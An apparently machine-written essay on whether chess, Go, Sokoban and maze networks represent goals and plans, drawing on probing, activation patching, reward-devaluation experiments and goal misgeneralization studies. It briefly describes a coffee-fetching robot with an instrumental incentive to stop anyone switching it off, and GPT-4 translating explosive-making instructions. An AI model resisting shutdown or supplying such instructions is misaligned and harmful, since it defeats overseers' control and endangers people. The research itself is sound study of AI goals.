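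For a while, Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation alongside the network and used it in positions that a large difference in material had almost decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers deleted it in the summer of 2023. It made up about a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo points, according to their explanation, which is reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. In one test, the version without it won 24,916 of 100,000 games, lost 25,592 and drew the rest. On its own, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Version 16.1 was the first release without it, and the Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 27 Elo points from all the changes in that version together.

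A program that gave away its queens would lose far more than 2 points, so the network must treat them as valuable in some way. It may have learned this indirectly from the hand-written piece values, which the searches that produced its first training data presumably used. AlphaZero is a cleaner test because it had only the results of its own games to learn from.

McGrath and colleagues estimated what pieces are worth to AlphaZero without looking at its activations at all. They tried to predict its value output from the differences $d$ between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens:

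$$\hat{v} = \tanh\bigl(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\bigr)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and dividing the other pieces' weights by the pawn's expresses their values in pawns. Material began to predict the value output at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter from about 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the piece weights had come close to the values chess players commonly accept, such as about nine pawns for a queen. Tomašev and colleagues had recovered piece values from AlphaZero by a similar regression in 2020.

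This doesn't show that AlphaZero has a number for the queen. Suppose a program has no piece values and scores a position by adding up the squares that each piece could reach if the board were otherwise empty. Averaged over all 64 squares, a queen reaches 22.75, a rook 14, a bishop 8.75 and a knight 5.25. If the pieces in the sample stand equally often on every square, a regression of the program's scores on the piece counts will recover these averages. Scaled so that a rook is worth 5, they look like this:

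| Piece | Recovered from the program | Shannon's value |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 8.1 | 9 |
| Rook | 5 | 5 |
| Bishop | 3.1 | 3 |
| Knight | 1.9 | 3 |

The knight comes out too low, but the other values are close to Shannon's. Yet the program contains neither 8.1 nor 22.75. It calculates how many squares each queen can reach from its current position, which is 21 in a corner and 27 in the centre. There is no stored number that someone could change to make the program value queens less.

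Even when a queen counts as nine pawns in a description of AlphaZero's output, the effect of winning one on the expected result depends on the rest of the position. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.1 and a queen has a weight of 0.9. Winning a queen always adds 0.9 to the sum inside the brackets. In a level position, this raises the prediction from 0 to 0.72. For a player who is already a rook and a bishop ahead, the prediction rises from 0.66 to 0.94, a gain of only 0.27.

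The probes give better evidence that AlphaZero computes something like a balance of material. A weighted sum of the input could produce this balance exactly by giving a queen the same weight on every square. But the sum would need hundreds of weights, which the penalty on the probe's weights discourages. McGrath and colleagues found that the difference in piece counts became readable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. They infer that the later layers hold a fairly compact evaluation of material, which the probe could use instead of adding up the pieces itself. That evaluation may be the network's nearest equivalent to program A's count.

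### From the concept to the goal

A probe can't show whether the network's moves depend on such a state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares the problem to finding jet streams in a climate model. An observer can find a jet stream in the simulated winds even if the model has no separate variable for one. Similarly, researchers may be able to decode something from a network that the network doesn't explicitly represent.

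Researchers usually test what causes a network's output by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes, but in chess it is hard to change one thing at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so if the network's output changed, the cause could be either the queen's safety or the check. Researchers can instead alter the network's activations directly, but this may create a state that no real position produces, and the network's behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

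*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment that adds a concept's direction to the activations of a chess network and measures how many puzzles the network then solves. The experiment uses half of the puzzles to choose the strength of the change and the other half to measure its effect, then compares the result with the effect of 50 random directions. If the concept's direction had no more effect than the random ones, the change in play would come from the disturbance, not the concept.

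Even if a state meaning "I can take the queen" affected the network's moves, it could be a belief rather than a goal. Schut and colleagues call capturing a piece an instrumental goal, and they also discuss a queen sacrifice, in which AlphaZero gives up a piece that its value output usually favours. Both descriptions help explain the moves, but neither requires the network to represent capturing or keeping a queen as a goal.

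A network that learned to lose at chess would need to recognise, at least as reliably as AlphaZero does, when it could take the opponent's queen, so that it could avoid doing so. A probe for whether the queen can be taken could score equally well on both networks, although they would use the information in opposite ways.

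## Whether trained networks represent the moves and targets ahead

AlphaZero's network represents pieces, threats and something like a balance of material, which are all facts about the current position. Someone who plays Nc7+ to win the queen also has a later move in mind, the knight's capture on a8. Program A's search reaches that capture at depth three. Program C, which plays without search, might also compute something about the capture, or it might choose the fork only from where the pieces stand now. A network uses look-ahead if information about later moves helps determine the move it plays now.

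### How activation patching works

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's policy network for look-ahead, with the search algorithm outside the network switched off. In one puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would have given away a knight. If Leela picks the knight move because of the mate, its activations should contain information about the rook's move to h4, and its choice should depend on that information.

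Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that copy information from some squares to others. At the end, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves use. In the puzzle, that would mean the list for h4, a square that plays no part in White's first move.

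Activation patching tests this guess by mixing two runs of the network. The researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on an altered copy, in which a small change on h6, a square on the same file as h4, greatly lowered the probability the network gave the knight move. They then ran the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered copy, and let the remaining layers continue. If the probability of the knight move falls, the network's output depended on the original numbers for that square. The two runs initially differ only on h6, and the numbers for h4 can differ later only if information has reached that square. A large effect at h4 therefore means that the network carried information there and then used it.

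They measured each effect by how far it lowered the log odds of the correct move. For a move with probability $p$,

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A drop of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 5% to 0.8%. Either way, it divides the odds by about 6.6, so researchers can compare effects on moves to which the network assigns very different probabilities.

The choice of alteration matters because taking the rook off the board, for example, would ruin the combination for a reason even a weak player could see. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected a smaller, weaker version. The differences between Leela's two runs were then more likely to involve something the weaker network misses, such as a mate after a sacrifice.

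### Leela's follow-up moves

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that the weaker network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded the ones that Leela got wrong, because they had no reason to expect to find the correct line inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The fork position would almost certainly have been discarded, because a fork that wins a queen is too easy. The results therefore apply to difficult positions, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela uses look-ahead everywhere.

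In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, because the difference between the runs began there. In the late layers, patching the square where the first move lands had the largest effect, because the network computes the move's score partly from there. In the middle layers, the most important square was the landing square of the follow-up, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

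Jenner and colleagues found no comparable evidence of the opponent's reply in the network. They suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply does not make the first move look worse.

Information on h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. Part of the route runs through one attention head, L12H12. For each position, this head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the weight for the link from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. Such a large effect from a single weight is striking, even in a minority of puzzles,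 because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights.

A follow-up move is usually good because of what the piece can do next. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose links resemble the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from carrying information out of the follow-up square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still register the move. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking links from a random square, made little difference.

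They also trained a probe to read the landing square of the follow-up from the activations. It gives each square $y$ a score:

$$\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c$$

$\mathbf{h}_y$ stands for the activations on square $y$ and $\mathbf{h}_{t_1}$ for those on the first move's landing square, while $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned in training. This probe is more powerful than a weighted sum because it multiplies activations from two squares. Attention heads compare squares in the same way, though, so the network could use anything the probe can read. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

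Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines. They also did not fully explain how the network arrives at that line.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on puzzles with longer solutions. Patching the landing square of the fifth half-move affected Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. A probe found the landing square of the seventh half-move more often in Leela than in a random network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

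The importance of L12H12 depends on the type of position. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands on a different square, as in the puzzle with the knight on g6. When the first three half-moves land on three different squares, patching any single head has little effect. The fork position is of this type, because the knight goes to c7, the king moves to a square such as d8, and the knight takes on a8. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head matters more in other lines.

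The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected contain an unusual number of sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the results were weaker for the selected puzzles where it doesn't. Their best evidence for look-ahead therefore comes from sacrifices and may not apply to an ordinary fork.

Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles that had two roughly equally good first moves and where Leela split its probability about evenly between them. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the lines against each other. L12H12 also seemed to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it came at the start of a line or later. Cruz thinks this suggests a general mechanism, but could not determine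 whether the network was planning or doing "sophisticated pattern matching".

### Winning lines that Leela does not play

Leela does not always play a winning line that its activations contain. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes thousands of puzzles in which the correct move is Leela's first choice partway through the network but not at the end. The researchers found them with the logit lens, a technique that reads a choice of move from each layer by switching off whatever later layers would have added and passing the result to the part of the network that scores moves. Play improves with depth, and in a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 351 for the bare input to 2268 for the whole network. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the correct knight sacrifice.

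The researchers followed the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues to collect 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. They also collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which some earlier layer solves but the whole network gets wrong. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required Leela to give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves were on the board. Leela could therefore finish every one of these combinations if someone else started it.

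To test whether a breakdown in look-ahead could explain the forgotten puzzles, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them and found that look-ahead mostly works as usual. Patching the follow-up square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

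The researchers also ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela chose instead. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. Program C never makes this comparison, but a search one half-move deep that used the value output would nearly always rank the correct move above program C's move in these puzzles.

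In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions include a sacrifice, 76.9% of the correct moves give check, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half the solutions end in checkmate. In two of the paper's detailed examples, a sacrifice (of a rook in one and a pawn in the other) would have led to the capture of the queen. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step and loses its place only in the final calculation.

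The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. They measured how much the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish 8's scores for factors such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers favour safety. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The most effective change, made at layer 13, gave less weight to the opponent's threats and allowed Leela to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

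This is good evidence that a preference for safety helps to suppress the winning moves, but the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover existing solutions. The published percentages imply that these puzzles make up more than 200 of the 519 new solutions. A network that plays riskier moves will do better on puzzles in any case, because so many of them are solved with a sacrifice.

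When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have strengthened the network's preference for that move over the safe one. They think such positions probably never came up in training, and that the preference for safe moves carried over from ordinary games, where it is usually right.

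A researcher might find a winning line represented in Leela's activations, show that this representation affects the probability of the line's first move, and predict that Leela will play that move. The prediction would fail in thousands of known positions. The represented line is one of several influences on the move, and the same could be true of a representation of winning the queen.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

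Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle game with no opponent. The player walks on a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

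Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to influence how it acts. To look for such sequences, they trained small probes on the activations for single squares. One kind predicted whether a box would later leave the square and, if so, in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself instead of the activations. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

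In levels with a short solution and a longer one, they then added the activity pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. With these edits in the last layer, the player took the long route and still solved the level in 98.8% of trials. Edits to a box's route instead of the player's succeeded in 80.6% of trials. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

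Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its routes. They didn't need probes, because individual channels (grids with one number for each square) already contain the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it to the right. The routes develop as follows:

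1. The boxes and targets in the input start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Learned weights extend each piece square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These travel back along a route and erase it, which lets an alternative take over.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

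The researchers tested these channels by clearing the information stored in them from earlier steps. Clearing all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. In 86.3% of trials, editing the channels for box movements made the player switch to an action the researchers had chosen. After they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

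Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer produced by training. In their view, the numbers in the path channels also work rather like values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network keeps the route with the highest numbers. But the path channels do not record how long a route is, even though the reward in training included a small penalty for every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. In Cummins's terms, the routes are explicit, but the preference for short ones is control-implicit.

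These edits change how a box reaches a target, but the boxes still have to end up on targets. They show that the network represents its plan and acts on it, but not that it represents having boxes on targets as a goal, because weights that start routes at target squares might be enough.

### A maze network with a movable destination

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always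 guessing that it would.

About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels with 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the location of the cheese. When they raised a single activation in one of these channels, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well.

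In another experiment, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The most likely move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but the channels could equally represent a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the high value would also redirect a network trained to avoid cheese, by steering it away from the new spot.

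### Ladders in Go

Ladders in Go, the diagonal chases that AlphaGo Zero learned late, require looking much further ahead. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 forum post, describes how the network of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, detects a ladder breaker, the distant stone that lets the chased stones escape. The researchers used activation patching and related methods to trace the network's evaluation of ladders to a small part of it. One channel was overwhelmingly important, and it appeared almost as early in the network as the design allows.

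The network could use a signal that spreads diagonally from the chased stones, one point per layer, to detect whether a stone stands in the way. It would then correctly predict the result of a long chase without representing any of the moves, which a person would follow one by one.

An expert Go player who commented on the post thinks that networks like Leela Zero learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work. The player cites positions in which Leela Zero cannot detect that a large group of stones is one move from capture, and an attack on KataGo, a stronger Go program, that captures a large circular group without the network detecting the danger. A program that correctly counted a group's free neighbouring points would not make these mistakes.

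### Plans or learned patterns

The three tests for explicit representation give different results for these networks:

| What the network represents | Reading | Dependence | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up moves in Leela's solved puzzles | Yes, with 92% accuracy | Yes | Partly: disrupting one line can favour another |
| Follow-up moves in Leela's forgotten puzzles | Yes, with up to 79% accuracy | Yes, but other influences decide the move | Unclear |
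| Routes in Sokoban | Yes, directly from the channels | Yes | Yes, for the route |
| Location of the cheese in the maze | Yes, in 11 channels | Yes | Partly: some places are hard to target |
| Ladder breakers in Leela Zero | Yes, mainly in one channel | Yes | Unclear |

All of Leela's results in this table could be explained without planning. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a rook can reach h4 afterwards. To use that pattern, it would have to bring information from one square to the other. Patching h4 or cutting the link between the squares would then lower the odds of the knight move, and a probe could find h4 in the activations. This explanation also fits Leela's heavy dependence on particular kinds of sacrifice and mate.

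Some of the other results would be surprising if Leela only recognised whole combinations. One attention head plays a similar part early and late in a line, and Leela depends on what a rook could do from a square it has not yet reached. These findings suggest that the network puts lines together from smaller parts, though those parts may still be learned patterns.

The Sokoban network shows that a network can plan using learned patterns. The weights that extend its routes are learned patterns that each cover only a few squares, but the network plans with them by applying them repeatedly to its own results and dropping routes that fail. Bush and colleagues found that it formed plans even in levels unlike those in its training, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play. There is evidence that Leela represents lines of moves and that these lines compete, but much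 less evidence that it builds a line, finds a fault in it and tries another. Leela also has only 15 layers in a single pass to do this.

Behaviour that looks planned is weaker evidence, even when the activations contain information about the future. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to survive in a large simulated landscape with food, water and predators. The simulated animals explored first and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. The researchers used a linear decoder to test whether the network's memory contained the animal's past and future positions. They call the behaviour "planning-like". But if an animal remembers where the food is and always walks to the patch it has eaten from least, a decoder could predict its position fifty steps ahead from its memory and habits, even if the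 animal had no representation of the journey.

Planning is particularly hard to distinguish from pattern recognition in an ordinary fork. Suppose researchers altered the fork position by adding a black bishop on d8, which could capture the knight on c7. Leela would presumably no longer choose Nc7+. If patching the activations at a8 from the altered position into the original lowered the odds of Nc7+, then a8 would contain information that the network uses to choose the fork. That information might be about capturing the queen there on the next move, or it might just help the network recognize the fork as a pattern, since the pattern includes the queen's square.

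## Telling a pursued target from a trained habit

Another way to test whether a program plays a fork to win the queen is to make the queen worthless and see whether the program still goes after it. Psychologists have run tests of this kind on rats since 1981. The tests also help answer whether an explicit target affects what a system does, a question Dennett and Fodor left open.

### Rats and spoiled food

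In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had earned and a control group to dislike the free food. The usual way to do this, which Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson describe in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

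The rats that had come to dislike the food they had earned pressed the lever less than the control group. The lever produced nothing during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to food they disliked. They must have remembered what the lever used to produce and combined this with their new dislike of it. If training had merely strengthened the tendency to press, both groups would have pressed equally often. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation.

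Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that after enough training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse if offered it. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough. Psychologists call this a habit because a signal or the surroundings trigger the action, and the food plays no part.

Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was on, and about half the tones brought none. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the food still made them press less. When every tone brought food and the total number of rewards was the same, the pressing became a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also reports that a surprising reward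 or a change of surroundings can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use two criteria for goal-directed action. According to *Actions and Habits* (2018), the animal must desire the outcome and believe that the action causes it, and the action must result from both. Devaluation tests the desire. In one test of the belief, which Balleine and colleagues attribute to Robert Rescorla, rats had a lever that earned one food and a chain that earned another. After Rescorla devalued one food, the rats cut back mainly on the action that earned it. A general loss of appetite would have affected both actions.

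Dickinson's definition, quoted in the lecture notes *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, requires representations of the causal link and of the outcome's current value. This is close to Fodor's view, but it comes with an experiment for testing whether an animal qualifies.

Devaluing a reward can affect the actions in a sequence differently. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They made some rats ill right after a session with the sugar water and others six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats made ill right away performed the last action less often than the others but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats reduced the first action only after tasting the sugar water again following the illness. A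 chess counterpart would be a player who stops capturing queens but keeps forking them.

If the procedure has only slightly reduced the food's appeal, a rat that keeps pressing may still be doing so to get the food, not out of habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that weak devaluation has led researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Results with people are less clear than those with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally in people.

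### Chess with the result reversed

To devalue the queen in chess, one can change what counts as winning. Suppose that a player who has nothing left but a king wins at once, that checkmate is a draw, and that the pieces move as before. (Chess players have a variant called losing chess, which also makes captures compulsory.) In this position it is White's turn:

```
8  . . . . . . . k
7  . . . . . . . .
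6  q . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . Q . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Under the ordinary rules, White should take the undefended queen on a6, since a king and queen can force checkmate against a bare king. Under the new rule, this capture loses immediately because it leaves Black with only a king. White should instead check the black king by moving the queen next to it, to h7. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen, which leaves White with only a king, so White wins.

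Program A, which searches and counts material, still takes the queen. It scores the capture at +9 and the queen's move to h7 at −9, because Black takes the queen there. Adding a rule to its search that the game ends after the capture doesn't help, because the evaluation function still returns +9 for the final position. Someone would have to edit the piece values. Reversing the sign of each value lets a search of two half-moves find the move to h7.

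Program B, which scores only finished games, adapts as soon as someone gives it the new rule. It needs to search only two half-moves ahead to find that the capture scores −1 and the move to h7 scores +1.

Program C, the trained network that plays without search, almost certainly takes the queen, because such captures nearly always led to wins in its training. Its input cannot specify the aim of the game, so it will keep taking queens until retraining on games under the new rule changes its weights.

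| Program | Move under the new rule | What has to change before it plays differently |
|---|---|---|
| A: search with piece values | Takes the queen | Its piece values |
| B: search that scores only results | Plays the queen to h7 | Only the rule for scoring finished games |
| C: network without search | Almost certainly takes the queen | Its weights, through retraining |

This comparison shows that an instrumental goal can be flexible without being explicit, provided the system can recalculate whether achieving it still helps. Program A has an explicit value for the queen, and that value keeps it from adapting. Program B has nothing that stands for winning the queen, yet it drops the capture at once because it scores the final outcome explicitly and works out the value of everything else from that.

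Program A meets both criteria from psychology for the goal of gaining material, but it fails the desire criterion for the goal of winning. If the rules changed how a knight moves, its search would use the new moves immediately, so it has something like an up-to-date belief about what its actions cause. Its trades would change just as quickly if someone edited the queen's value. But its preference for material doesn't depend on whether material still helps it to win.

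Program C's failure is harder to interpret. The network may be acting out of habit, with no representation of what the capture leads to. Or it may represent checkmate as its goal and pursue it by a reasonable route, since nothing in its input shows that checkmate no longer wins, whereas rats in a devaluation experiment taste the food and fall ill. Retraining the network wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a habit also fades once it is no longer rewarded. To avoid this problem, Adams and Dickinson gave their rats no food during the test.

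A fairer test for program C would devalue the queen in a way the network could detect from the board. The position in which taking the queen allows checkmate does this, but training contains many positions like it, so the network could have learned when to make an exception without evaluating the consequences. The test would need a kind of exception that never came up in training but follows from things the network had learned separately. Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, tests a different kind of generalisation because it makes the positions unfamiliar without changing the aim of the game.

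AlphaZero would probably do better in this position with its tree search on. If the search used the new rule, any simulation that took the queen would return a loss, and one that reached Black's capture on h7 would return a win. Earlier in the game, when few simulations reach the end, the engine would still tend to gather material that it should be giving away.

### When an outcome counts as intended

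An experimenter can also guarantee an outcome instead of making it worthless. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base a formal definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, as long as that action also brought about the outcome. Their simplest example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

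Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. The outcomes in a set $Y$ count as intended if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\bigl[\,U \mid \text{outcomes in } Y \text{ fixed as they would be under } \pi\,\bigr]$$

and no smaller set satisfies the same condition. (The full definition also requires the smallest set of circumstances in which to fix the outcomes.) The bar means that an outside intervention fixes these outcomes, whichever policy the agent follows.

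Suppose a fork wins Black's queen and raises White's chance of winning from 50% to 95%, while a quiet move leaves it at 50%. If Black were certain to lose the queen after the quiet move too, White's chance would also be 95%. The fork would then be no better than the quiet move, so the condition holds and White intends to win the queen. The fork also moves White's knight away from the centre. If the knight were certain to leave the centre after the quiet move too, White's chance would still be about 50%. The fork would still be better, so the condition fails and moving the knight away from the centre is a side effect.

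By this definition, program B can intend to win the queen although it assigns the queen no value. Ward and colleagues want the definition to cover such instrumental goals. They describe a robot that fetches coffee and must first get beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off. The robot intends each of these steps, because it would skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier derived the same condition for instrumental incentives.

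Winning the game also passes the test, so the test alone doesn't separate final goals from instrumental ones. Devaluation can separate them. If White stops going after the queen once queens no longer help to win, winning the queen was an instrumental goal. If White keeps going after it despite knowing this, winning the queen was at least partly a final goal.

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. An observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. They applied the second version to the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys, then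 moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". Getting the user to say "monkey" therefore counted as an instrumental goal.

The test can mislead when the sentence added to guarantee one outcome also gives the model new information, as happened in another of their cases. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to harmlessness over helpfulness.

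The same difficulty affects program C. If someone removed the black queen from the fork position, the network would probably stop playing Nc7+. Under the behavioural version, that would be evidence that the network intended to win the queen. But a network that only recognised the fork as a pattern would also stop. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can have intentions under their behavioural version, and think it is best suited to systems that behave much like rational agents.

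### Coins, keys and chests

Games with simple pictures make it easier to separate a goal from whatever accompanied it in training. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers moved the coin after training. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the trained network usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing coins at random within the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the network to learn to collect them anywhere.

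Ward and colleagues use the earlier experiment as a test of intention. When the researchers put the coin right in front of the first network, so that it was certain to get the coin, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain the run. The network might have a habit of moving right, a final goal of reaching the end, or a faulty concept in which the end wall is part of what marks the coin. Putting walls at both ends, or starting the player on the right, could help to separate a habit of moving right from a goal of reaching a particular place.

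An experiment with keys and chests comes closer to the question about queens, because a key is useful only for what it opens. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network in mazes where it earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest required a key (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

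The network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This worked well in training because keys were scarce and there was nearly always a chest to open.

A follow-up study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), shows why training may not correct this. It compares the real goal, opening chests, with a substitute that also rewards collecting keys for their own sake. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, a player with either goal does best to collect all the keys and open three chests, although the substitute favours getting the keys somewhat earlier. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, three keys are enough to open every chest, but a player who also values keys makes long detours for the other seven. A network trained almost entirely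 on mazes with scarce keys therefore gets little feedback about which goal is right.

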